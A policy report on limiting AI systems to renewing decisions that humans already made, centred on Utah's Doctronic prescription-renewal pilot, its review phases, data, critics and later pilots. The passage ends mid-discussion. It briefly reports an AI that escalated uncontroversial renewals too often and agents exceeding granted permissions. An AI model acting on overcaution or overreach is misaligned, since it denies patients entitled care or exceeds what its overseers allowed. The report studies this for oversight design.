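# Limiting AI Authority to Continuing Decisions Humans Already Made

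## What it means to let an AI continue decisions but not make them

Suppose a physician prescribes a patient 90 days of a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. When the tablets run low, the patient opens a website where an AI system reads the label on the old bottle, asks about side effects and other medicines, and authorizes another 90 days of the same tablets at the same dose. The system cannot raise the dose, switch the patient to another drug, or prescribe anything to someone who has no prescription yet. A pilot in Utah works on roughly these terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use an AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start or change a treatment.

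An AI in that position has *continuation-only authority*, which is permission to extend, renew or maintain a human decision, but not to make a new one. The idea also applies outside medicine. A bank could let an AI roll over a credit line that a loan officer approved, or a company could let one renew a contractor's building pass each quarter. In each case a person made the *original decision*, and the AI only keeps it in force.

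### The decision as a record

Whether an AI has continued a decision or made a new one depends on what counts as the same decision. Writing the decision down as a record with six parts makes this easier to judge.

| Part of the record | In the beta-blocker case | May a renewal change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The prescribing physician | No |
| What action | Supply this drug at this strength | No |
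| For whom or what | This patient | No |
| On which conditions | One tablet each morning; call the clinic if the pulse drops too low | No |
| On which premises | The patient has high blood pressure, has no asthma and takes no interacting drug | No, though the AI may check them |
| For how long | 90 days | Yes, up to a fixed maximum |

The original decision can be written as D = (w, a, s, c, p, t), where the letters stand for the six rows in order. A renewal yields D′ = (w, a, s, c, p, t′), which differs only in its term. The new term needs an upper limit, because an AI that could renew for thirty years would in effect be issuing a lifetime prescription that the physician never wrote.

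Conditions and premises are easy to confuse. A condition is part of the instruction and is usually written down. A premise is a fact that the original decision relied on and that must still be true for the decision to remain right. Premises often go unwritten. A prescription, for example, rarely lists the diseases the patient does not have. An AI can therefore check only the premises that somebody thought to give it.

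A renewal also may not replace the original reason for a prescription with a new one. Suppose a physician prescribed a beta blocker for high blood pressure. Beta blockers also prevent migraine, and the patient's headaches have stopped, but their blood pressure has returned to normal. If an AI renews the prescription because of the headaches, it makes a new decision even though the tablets are the same, because no physician judged that this patient should take the drug for migraine.

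The first row matters because a renewal has to be traceable to a particular person's order. Without that link, an auditor could not tell the renewal from a prescription the AI had written by itself. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had authorization to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

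The verbs in the definition differ in what happens to the end date. An AI *extends* a decision by postponing the end of the current term. It *renews* one by starting a new term when the old one ends. It *maintains* a decision that has no end date by continuing to do what the decision requires, such as keeping an address on a blocklist. Maintenance needs the most care because no end date forces anyone to review the decision, so whoever sets up the system has to add a review interval. Where the difference does not matter, "renewal" can refer to all three. A cycle is one term of the decision, from one renewal to the next.

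### What the AI can do at the end of a term

When a decision's term runs out, the AI can only renew the decision, escalate the case to a person, or let the decision lapse. It cannot renew a prescription at half the dose, for example, even if half the dose might be sensible.

A developer can build this limit into the software itself. The AI gets a single command that takes the number of an existing record and a length of time, with no field for a drug or a dose. If the AI calculates that a lower dose would be better, it can only act on that by escalating. Instructing the AI not to change doses is weaker, because it would still be able to change them. Bucci and Lu make the general point in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that where controls are missing, systems act to the limits of what they *can* do rather than what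 they *may* do.

Bucci and Lu also recommend that a system refuse any action it cannot verify its authority to take. This is a safe default for most computer permissions, because a refusal leaves things as they were. It works less well for prescription renewals, because the patient runs out of tablets if the AI refuses and does nothing else. Doubtful cases should therefore go to a person. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes such a rule for the Doctronic pilot, under which the AI must escalate to a physician when a case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Even then, the prescription lapses if the physician doesn't answer before its term ends.

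### How the pattern differs from other limits on AI

Schemes for limiting AI agents mostly specify how closely a person has to be involved. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), for instance, sorts financial tasks into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In lending, the levels run from retrieving an applicant's credit data to approving, denying or pricing the loan. None of the levels covers an AI that may continue an approved loan but may not approve one.

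*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer, because it separates *autonomy* (how much human involvement the system requires) from *agency* (what the system can perceive and affect). An AI that renews prescriptions unsupervised would have high autonomy and low agency. So would an AI that issues very small new loans unsupervised, even though it decides who gets them. Continuation-only authority depends on where the decision came from, which neither dimension measures.

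Continuation-only authority differs from the two most common arrangements in how often a person judges each case. When a person must approve every action, each case is judged every time. When the AI may act freely within set limits, such as any drug on a list or any payment under $500, a person judges the limits but not the individual cases. Under continuation-only authority, a person judges each case once, and again only if the AI escalates it. These arrangements can overlap, as in Utah's pilot, which began with a physician approving every renewal.

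How strictly approval of every action limits an AI depends on how people respond to the requests, even though it sounds like the strictest of these options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examined whether users could restrain an agent by writing standing rules for it. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", so they had to decide while the agent was working, and they approved many actions outside their original requests. This is some reason to decide matters before the agent starts, but it isn't evidence that people make good decisions in advance, and the study concerned permissions for agents, not renewals.

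The word "continue" also needs a narrow reading, because otherwise it would cover every decision an AI makes. The psychologist Joshua Greene, speaking to the Future of Life Institute, asked what decision an AI could make that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. On the loosest reading, an AI that turns down a loan applicant is continuing the bank's decision to install it. The definition rules this out by requiring that a person has already decided the particular case. A person's request is not enough either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and in the prescription example that is the patient, who has no power to prescribe.

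AI safety writing appears to have no established name for this pattern, so this report uses the descriptive phrase "continuation-only authority." The nearest general term is probably *attenuation*, which Bucci and Lu use for any delegation that passes on only part of the delegator's authority. Continuation-only authority fits this definition because the physician can start, change, continue and stop a treatment but passes on only the power to continue it.

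### The case for it

The main attraction of this arrangement is that a responsible person has already looked at the case. The physician examined this patient, considered other drugs and chose this one. When an AI works inside general limits instead, no one has made that kind of judgment about the particular patient.

The AI also has few possible actions. For one prescription on Utah's terms, it has five options: renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, escalate, or let the prescription lapse. According to a memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), about 190 drugs are eligible for the pilot, so an AI free to prescribe from the same list would have far more options, even before considering dose. Having fewer options also makes checking easier, because an auditor can compare the renewal with the original record and look for any difference other than the term. Mistakes remain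 possible, but they take a few known forms, chiefly continuing a decision after it has stopped being right and ending one that should have continued.

That second mistake can be serious, which is the remaining argument for letting an AI renew prescriptions. DeRosa, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist Allowances for the Dispensing of Emergency or Continuation of Therapy*, note that abruptly stopping a beta blocker can send blood pressure or heart rate back up, and they cite a patient in Ohio who died after failing to get an insulin refill over the New Year holiday. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate of about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missed medicine, including cost, forgetfulness and side effects, so it gives little idea of how many deaths easier renewals would prevent.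 Whatever that number is, the argument is still sound, because doing nothing can harm a patient whose treatment is already under way.

The effect of letting an AI continue a decision depends on the kind of decision. A prescription or a credit line gives people something they rely on, but a frozen bank account or a travel ban restricts them until it lapses. An AI that renews such restrictions easily and on time removes what may have been the affected person's best chance of having the decision reconsidered.

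### Older models in law and pharmacy

United States law has long distinguished *ministerial* acts from *discretionary* ones. An official performs a ministerial act by following a law, a procedure or a superior's instruction without exercising individual judgment, as when a court clerk enters a judge's order. A discretionary act requires judgment. A court can order an official to carry out a ministerial duty, but it cannot use the same kind of order to dictate how the official exercises discretion.

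Continuation-only authority is in effect an attempt to limit the AI to ministerial acts. Matching the name on a bottle to the patient's identity is clearly ministerial. Even establishing facts can be ministerial if a fixed rule then determines what follows from them. Judging whether a drug still suits the patient is harder to classify. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement with Utah, treats this judgment as ministerial by referring to "repetitive administrative tasks". But the state's own memorandum of May 2026 says the company is, "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

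The rule against sub-delegation rests on a related idea. When a statute gives a discretionary power to one public body, common-law courts generally do not let that body pass the power to another, because the legislature chose the first body to exercise it. The body may still use helpers to carry out what it has decided, and an AI that only continues decisions looks like such a helper. But courts also fault an authority that follows its own policy so rigidly that it stops genuinely considering individual cases. An agency that let an AI renew its decisions indefinitely might be faulted for this even if it complied with the rule against sub-delegation.

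The rules for pharmacists are the closest working model. Most US states let a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber dispense more of a medicine that the patient already takes. The Oregon Board of Pharmacy's *Continuation of Therapy* (2024) allows a pharmacist to extend a prescription with the same drug, dose and directions, which is nearly the test in the table above. Each extension may cover at most 60 days, and a patient can have two per medicine in any twelve months. After that, the pharmacist must refer the patient to a clinician. The protocol remains in force, and the Oregon Board of Pharmacy's *Permanent Administrative Order BP 7-2026* (2026) removed only its language on early refills of medicines for opioid use disorder. The same order adopted separate protocols for those medicines, one for starting care and another for "Continuation/Modification", so Oregon does not always separate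 continuing a treatment from changing it.

Other states are stricter. The Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Prescription forms* (2025) allows a one-time supply of up to 72 hours, after which the pharmacist has seven working days to notify the prescriber. The Utah Code's *Emergency refills* section bars a pharmacy from giving a second emergency refill on the same prescription. In the survey by DeRosa and colleagues, 28 states had rules before the COVID-19 pandemic on how often a pharmacist could give an emergency refill, and 17 of them allowed it only once. These refills supply the patient until the prescriber can be reached, whereas an AI renewal takes over part of the prescriber's routine work and can be repeated at the end of the next term.

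### The assumption underneath

The worry behind such caps is old. In 1868 the Academy of Medicine in New York asked the city's druggists not to repeat prescriptions with active ingredients unless a physician ordered it in writing. Its resolution, printed in *Druggists Renewing Prescriptions*, called the physician "the only competent judge" of whether a renewal was proper. In a legal opinion printed the same year in *Renewal of Prescriptions by Druggists*, the attorney J. D. Harnett compared the druggist to a merchant who receives an order for one barrel of flour and keeps delivering barrels. He thought it more important, though, that the patient's health may have changed so that the medicine no longer suits it, and that the druggist has no opportunity of knowing this. An 1869 editorial, *Unauthorized Renewal of Prescriptions*, mentioned prescriptions renewed for years but granted that people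 used them fairly in the great majority of cases.

As Harnett had found, continuation-only authority rests on the assumption that a decision that was right at the start stays right. Comparing a renewal with the original record does not test this assumption. An AI can match every entry in the record and still renew a prescription that any physician would now cancel. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the point for AI agents in general that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed.

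A state that permits one emergency refill relies on this assumption once, for a few days or weeks. An AI that renews a prescription every 90 days relies on it about four times a year, each time further from the physician's examination. The following sections examine whether the assumption still holds after repeated renewals, as facts change, small alterations add up and human reviewers look less closely.

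## How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions, and what has happened so far

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in the United States, so Utah had to set aside some of its own rules before an AI could renew prescriptions. Under what the state calls regulatory mitigation, a profession's regulator promises not to enforce certain rules against one named company for a limited time, and the company reports data that help the state decide whether to change the rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed such an agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, mainly cited poor access to care: all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

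### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service, and photographs an old label or the bottle. The AI reads the drug, dose and prescribing details from the picture and checks that the name matches the verified identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. Surescripts connects to about 95% of pharmacies, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). If the search finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

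These checks establish that a person made an original decision and that the AI has the current version of it. The agreement then requires the AI to go through eight matters with the patient:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
2. the condition the drug is for
3. whether it is working
4. side effects
5. other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug calls for
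7. allergies
8. symptoms connected with the drug or the condition

The first item checks the record, and the other seven check the premises behind the prescription. This makes the pilot more careful than only comparing the renewal with the original prescription, but most of the answers come from the patient. The sixth item, for instance, covers whether the patient has had a blood test, but not the result.

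The second item is difficult because a label often leaves out the reason for a prescription. If the patient names a different condition from the one the physician prescribed the drug for, the AI may have no document showing the difference.

If the AI finds a renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the patient's pharmacy an order marked as coming from an AI. Doubtful cases go to a physician. The pharmacist can refer the order back to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

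One gap in this arrangement is that the agreement has the AI turn patients away with an email address for technical support when it cannot read the label or match the name. A patient with a smudged label could run out of tablets without any clinician knowing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Frequently Asked Questions* lists identity or record mismatches among the events that send a case to a person, so practice may have improved.

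### What the agreement limits and what it leaves open

The agreement limits the AI to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for 192 listed drugs. These fall into nine classes, from cardiovascular drugs to eye drops, and exclude controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. The state later removed butalbital, an ingredient in a combination headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

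The agreement does not specify how many times a medicine can be renewed before the patient must see a clinician, which is the most important limit on repeated renewals. It allows "a limited number" of renewals per medicine, determined by the accepted standard of care for that medicine, and the visit can be in person or by telehealth. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ repeats this without giving a figure. With 90-day terms, a limit of two would bring the patient to a clinician after about six months, and a limit of eight after about two years. Oregon's published limit for pharmacists is two extensions per medicine in twelve months.

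The workflow also has no step for telling the original prescriber about the renewal. A physician who wants to see a patient again, and expects them to come in when their medication runs out, may not learn that the AI has renewed the prescription for another 90 days.

### How review is meant to loosen

Physicians check the AI's work in three phases. In the first, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the AI sends it. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. The later section on human review covers how much physicians can catch with a sample of that size.

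Accounts of when the pilot's first phase ends differ because the state changed the rule. The agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state's FAQ gives the earlier threshold as 250 prescriptions overall and the current one as 250 in each medication group, with each group advancing separately and only with the Office's approval. Medical Economics (2026) reported a threshold of 250 decisions in each drug class on 8 January, and Deseret News (2026) reported in April that all nine classes had to reach 250. The FAQ does not date the change, but the January article suggests that Doctronic was using the stricter count from about the time it launched.

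The stricter count matters most for drugs that are less common and more dangerous. Only five of the 192 listed drugs are in the blood thinner class. If patients requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals would include about six or seven blood thinners, and under the old rule the AI could then have begun sending blood thinner renewals to pharmacies without prior approval. Under the new rule, the class would reach 250 only after about 9,600 total requests. Real demand is uneven, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the change keeps physicians involved longer for the drug classes where they have seen the fewest cases.

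The agreement lists the measures that reviewers must track in each phase, including the concordance rate (the share of reviewed cases in which the physician agrees with the AI), but sets no passing threshold for any of them.

Utah set stricter terms for its second renewal pilot, with the company Legion Health. This pilot covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs a concordance rate above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The terms also list the findings that require Legion to send a patient to a clinician at once: suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, and pregnancy. Doctronic's list includes several antidepressants of the same kind, so a patient taking one could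 in principle choose between two state-approved services with different safeguards.

### What the first nine months produced

About three months after launch, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic analyzed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

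The fullest figures came on 22 October 2026 from the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, which had obtained the data Doctronic reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, summarizes them. Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and led both reviewing physicians to disagree with the AI. Doctronic has said publicly that its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time and that no adverse events occurred.

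The second figure means about three requests in four did not end with a renewal completed by the AI. Bihorac's summary does not break down these requests, which could include escalations, refusals, drugs outside the list and patients who gave up. Many were probably escalations. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

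That is the safer way to err, but it costs the company money. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and Medical Economics reported that patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician. The company's proposal lists the usual price of that visit as $39. The state's FAQ says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but at these prices Doctronic would save a physician's time with each case it stopped escalating.

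It is hard to calculate an error rate from the 13 disputed renewals without knowing how many cases the physicians reviewed. Both physicians disagreed with the AI in about 0.6% of cases if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, but in more than 2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed. Disagreement from both physicians is stronger evidence of a mistake than disagreement from one, which may reflect that doctor's habits.

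The 97% figure has a similar weakness because it combines approvals and denials. The agreement requires Doctronic to report concordance separately for each, which matters because wrongly approving a blood thinner and wrongly refusing one harm patients in different ways. At face value, 97% would fall below both of Legion's pass marks, although Legion handles different drugs and cases.

It is also lower than the figure the state cited before the pilot had results. On 7 January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quoted a state spokesperson's figure of more than 99% agreement with doctors. That figure probably comes from a study cited in Doctronic's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, its patients had new complaints, so it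 is weak evidence about whether an existing prescription should continue.

For most or all of this period, physicians also reviewed the AI's orders before prescriptions reached patients. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that human doctors were still reviewing every order. If only renewals completed by the AI count toward the 250, at most two of the nine drug groups could have reached that threshold by the end of September, because three would have needed 750 renewals. The absence of reported adverse events therefore mostly reflects an AI working with a physician, and is little evidence of how the AI would do alone.

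The published figures are even less informative about repeated renewals. They count requests without separating a patient's first renewal from their third, and nine months covers only three full 90-day terms. Even a perfect concordance rate over that period would not show whether the AI's decisions remain sound after two or three years.

Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's numbers for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic. That is better than relying on the company's own reports, but it comes late for a pilot whose agreement ran for twelve months. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had earlier summarized a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, noting that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment.

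### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In its letter of 20 April 2026, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Its members worried that the AI would authorize renewals without the clinical oversight they considered necessary, and Perrone reports that they cited side effects and drug interactions. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that renewal decisions are often more complex than they first appear.

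The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed when they return after six months. The pilot's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day to suspend the pilot. Its main reason was that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care," according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It also noted that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the Office could modify or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to look at the data as they came in.

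The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger in April, but a weaker one to the board's underlying objection, because the first phase is meant to test whether physicians can stop reviewing each renewal. The reply includes a promise that the AI must show "consistent safety" before the next phase, but no number to define "consistent". Both sides could have agreed on one while physicians were still checking every renewal. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office, so physicians at least have a place to argue for a number.

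### What the AI can see

Much of this dispute is about what Doctronic can know about a patient. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not why the physician prescribed it or what the patient's last blood test found. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should also have to consult the patient's electronic health record. The Office acknowledges that a record may contain laboratory trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. A note may show that a physician has stopped a drug while the prescription still looks active in the dispensing data.

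The Office considered three options:

- **Option A** would let the AI renew only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on their first or second visit to the platform.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps. Patients could decline, and the company would record their reasons.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

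The Office recommended B. An estimated 10% to 25% of adults nationally have no primary care provider, and one estimate for Utah is 22%, so a strict rule might exclude the people who would benefit most from easier renewals. The Office also argued that many renewals already rely on little information. Pharmacists in most states can continue a medicine based on dispensing history, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never treated, and busy clinics often approve requests with limited review.

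The comparison is partly fair, but the strongest objection to it comes from the memorandum itself. Emergency physicians can examine the patient, and local pharmacists may know the patient. The pilot has neither advantage, and it covers chronic disease, where the Office concedes that information gathered over time matters most.

The Office also argues for B over A on the grounds that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the list itself. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum calls kidney function relevant; levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose physicians adjust by blood test; and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the memorandum proposes a blood test. Option B may still be the right balance between safety and access, but it needs a better argument.

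For some of the riskier drugs, the Office proposed rules of their own.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Before each renewal, ask about bleeding, neurological signs, new interacting drugs and medical procedures, and escalate if any answer is yes. First supply of 30 days, physician visit at about day 90, then physician review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file |
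| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are corticosteroids | No AI renewal of short courses with a falling dose. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterward |
| Chlorthalidone | A basic blood chemistry test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90 |

For these drugs, the proposal sets deadlines for seeing a physician, which the agreement does not. For example, a patient on long-term prednisone could receive at most two 30-day renewals before a physician had to see them. The proposal bases each drug's interval on how that drug can cause harm, which makes more sense than one limit for the whole list.

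It is unclear whether most of these rules took effect. The contract changes listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ include the removal of flecainide and butalbital and the new way of counting to 250, but not Option B, the screening questions or the physician visits.

In August, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues, returned to the information problem. It noted that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers write, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. This criticism is more basic than saying that the AI might reason badly. If the system cannot see laboratory results, even a perfectly designed rule to escalate patients with failing kidneys will miss a patient who does not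 know their kidneys are failing.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

The same researchers argue that automated renewal obscures who is responsible for a mistake. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a clinician who has a license and an insurer. In the pilot, responsibility may be spread among the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. The researchers report that those terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration.

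By May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had proposed in its memorandum that Doctronic delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice and stop applying a damages cap, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, to the pilot's renewals. If the researchers' 31 August article described the terms then in force, Doctronic had not made all the changes almost four months later.

The state answers that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and that companies must have malpractice insurance or set aside money for claims. Patients also keep their right to sue. But the agreement weakens the protection that the physician's name provides, because the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handles, as long as the provider has no direct contact with the patient.

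That name also usually doesn't identify the physician who examined the patient and chose the drug, although the state says Doctronic can give a pharmacist that physician's details on request. The agreement excuses the company from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. This makes it harder for the next clinician to learn what the AI asked and what the patient answered.

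### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. One, with August AI, covers renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the other two cover care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond continuation-only authority because the AI assesses the patient and chooses a treatment that no physician has already chosen for that patient.

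According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. Nolla can apply to move to weekly review once its AI has reached a concordance rate of at least 95% over hundreds of cases without missing any mandatory stops. A serious adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

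| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew | Renew | Diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions |
| Medicines | About 190, mostly for chronic conditions | Psychiatric maintenance drugs | Acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Approval before sending | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Two physicians, throughout the first stage |
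| Concordance rate needed to advance | None given in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed mandatory stop |
| Last stage of review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

The AI with the most authority has a lower pass mark than Legion's. This may make sense because physicians have more room to disagree reasonably about which acne cream to start than about whether to continue an antidepressant, and a poor choice of cream usually does less damage. The Office likewise says it is less willing to allow a trial when a wrong answer could do more harm and would be harder to undo.

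By that test, continuing a decision is not always safer than making a new one. Renewing apixaban for someone with an undiscovered ulcer could kill them, while a badly chosen first prescription for azelaic acid will probably irritate the patient's skin. The limit to renewals is easy to state and check, which is roughly the reason the Office gives for starting there, but it is only a rough guide to risk.

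Mello had warned about this kind of widening in the spring, when Utah had just approved Legion. Mello considered most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that people approve one use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they first expected. The first prescriptions followed within months. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

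The history only partly supports that warning. The state granted the power to start prescriptions to a different company, in a separate agreement, after clinicians had reviewed the proposal. Doctronic's AI did not gain that power by renewing enough prescriptions. Doctronic was also open about its ambition. Its 2025 proposal called renewals an "ideal starting point" and described an AI that might one day manage chronic conditions. Still, the state approved AI to start prescriptions when volunteers were only beginning to check the results of the renewals, so it cannot have relied much on verified evidence from the earlier pilot.

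### Whether the state extended the pilot

Doctronic's permission also had a term of twelve months from the last signature, ending on 24 October 2026, and the company had to request any extension at least 30 days before then. The agreement allows one extension of up to twelve months, while the state's FAQ gives a maximum of two. Continuing the pilot is, according to the FAQ, "a decision this office has to make rather than an automatic renewal." In this report's terms, the state requires a fresh decision about Doctronic each year, but it has published no comparable interval for decisions about Doctronic's patients.

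It is not clear from the public record whether the pilot was extended. The FAQ still lists October 2026 as the end date and mentions no extension. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic described the service in the present tense, as available to patients in Utah for $4, but did not mention an extension either. If Doctronic was still renewing prescriptions then, it would have needed the state's approval to continue.

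## Where renewing ends and deciding begins

Utah barred the AI from changing a dose, which made the boundary between renewing and deciding fairly easy to find. The boundary is harder to find for other decisions, because prices rise, manufacturers drop products, and people ask to continue things that ran out months ago. Anyone who limits an AI to continuing decisions humans have already made needs a way to tell a renewal from a new decision that resembles one.

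### Five conditions for a renewal

An act counts as a renewal if it keeps the original decision's action, object, conditions and purpose, and that decision is still live. A decision is live until its term ends or someone with the power to withdraw or replace it does so. The table applies this test to a pass that a building manager issued to an elevator mechanic.

| Condition | A renewal | A new decision |
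|---|---|---|
| Same action | The pass opens the lobby and the elevator shafts | It also opens the server room |
| Same object | It belongs to this mechanic | It goes to a colleague from the same firm |
| Same conditions | Weekdays only, with an escort | The AI drops the escort |
| Same purpose | Repairing the elevators | The repairs are finished, and the mechanic now services the heating |
| Live original decision | The pass runs until Friday | The pass ran out last month |

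A program can check most of this by comparing two records. Purpose is harder to check because people often leave it out of the record, and deciding whether an activity serves it takes some judgment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in its model of permissions for AI agents that change over time. A program can check mechanically what an action would affect, but checking whether the action fits the user's goal may take interpretation, and a cautious program will refuse some legitimate actions. For prescriptions, the AI should escalate doubts about purpose rather than refuse, while some days remain in the term.

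A single decision also has to meet all five conditions by itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes how software goes wrong when it checks such conditions separately. In a hypothetical medical case, a physician approves a drug based on a January blood test, and that approval stays in force. In June, a second physician approves the drug based on a new test but then withdraws the approval. If software checks separately for a live approval and for an approval based on the latest test, it finds January's for the first check and June's for the second. Both checks pass, even though no live approval is based on the latest test.

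Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require one complete justification at the moment the action takes effect, with every fact tied to the approval it belongs to. The timing matters because a physician might cancel a prescription in the minutes after the AI checks it and before the order reaches the pharmacy.

### Prices, substitutes, permissions and lapses

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for cleaning, and the supplier wants $103,000 to continue. The AI may renew at that price if the original contract ties the price to an inflation index and the index rose 3%, because a person has already agreed to the formula and the AI only applies it. If the supplier just asks for 3% more, accepting is a new decision, even though the price is the same.

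European law on public contracts draws a similar line. The EU (2014) lets public bodies modify an existing contract without a new procurement if the original documents clearly and precisely provided for the change. Its companion directive for utilities gives price revision clauses as an example. Without this limit, a public body could hold an open competition and then renegotiate the winner's price in private.

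Replacing a discontinued product is more clearly a new decision. Suppose a hospital orders the same gloves every month until the manufacturer replaces them with a new model at the same price. An AI that orders the new model is buying something nobody at the hospital chose, and some staff may be allergic to it if it contains latex. The hospital could have left the AI little to decide by naming acceptable substitutes in advance, but the phrase "or equivalent" would still require the AI to judge which gloves qualify.

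A product can also change while its name stays the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a software tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service. Its name and the inputs it accepts are unchanged, but somebody has to reassess whether the existing permission covers it. Comparing names is therefore not enough, and the record should identify the version a person approved.

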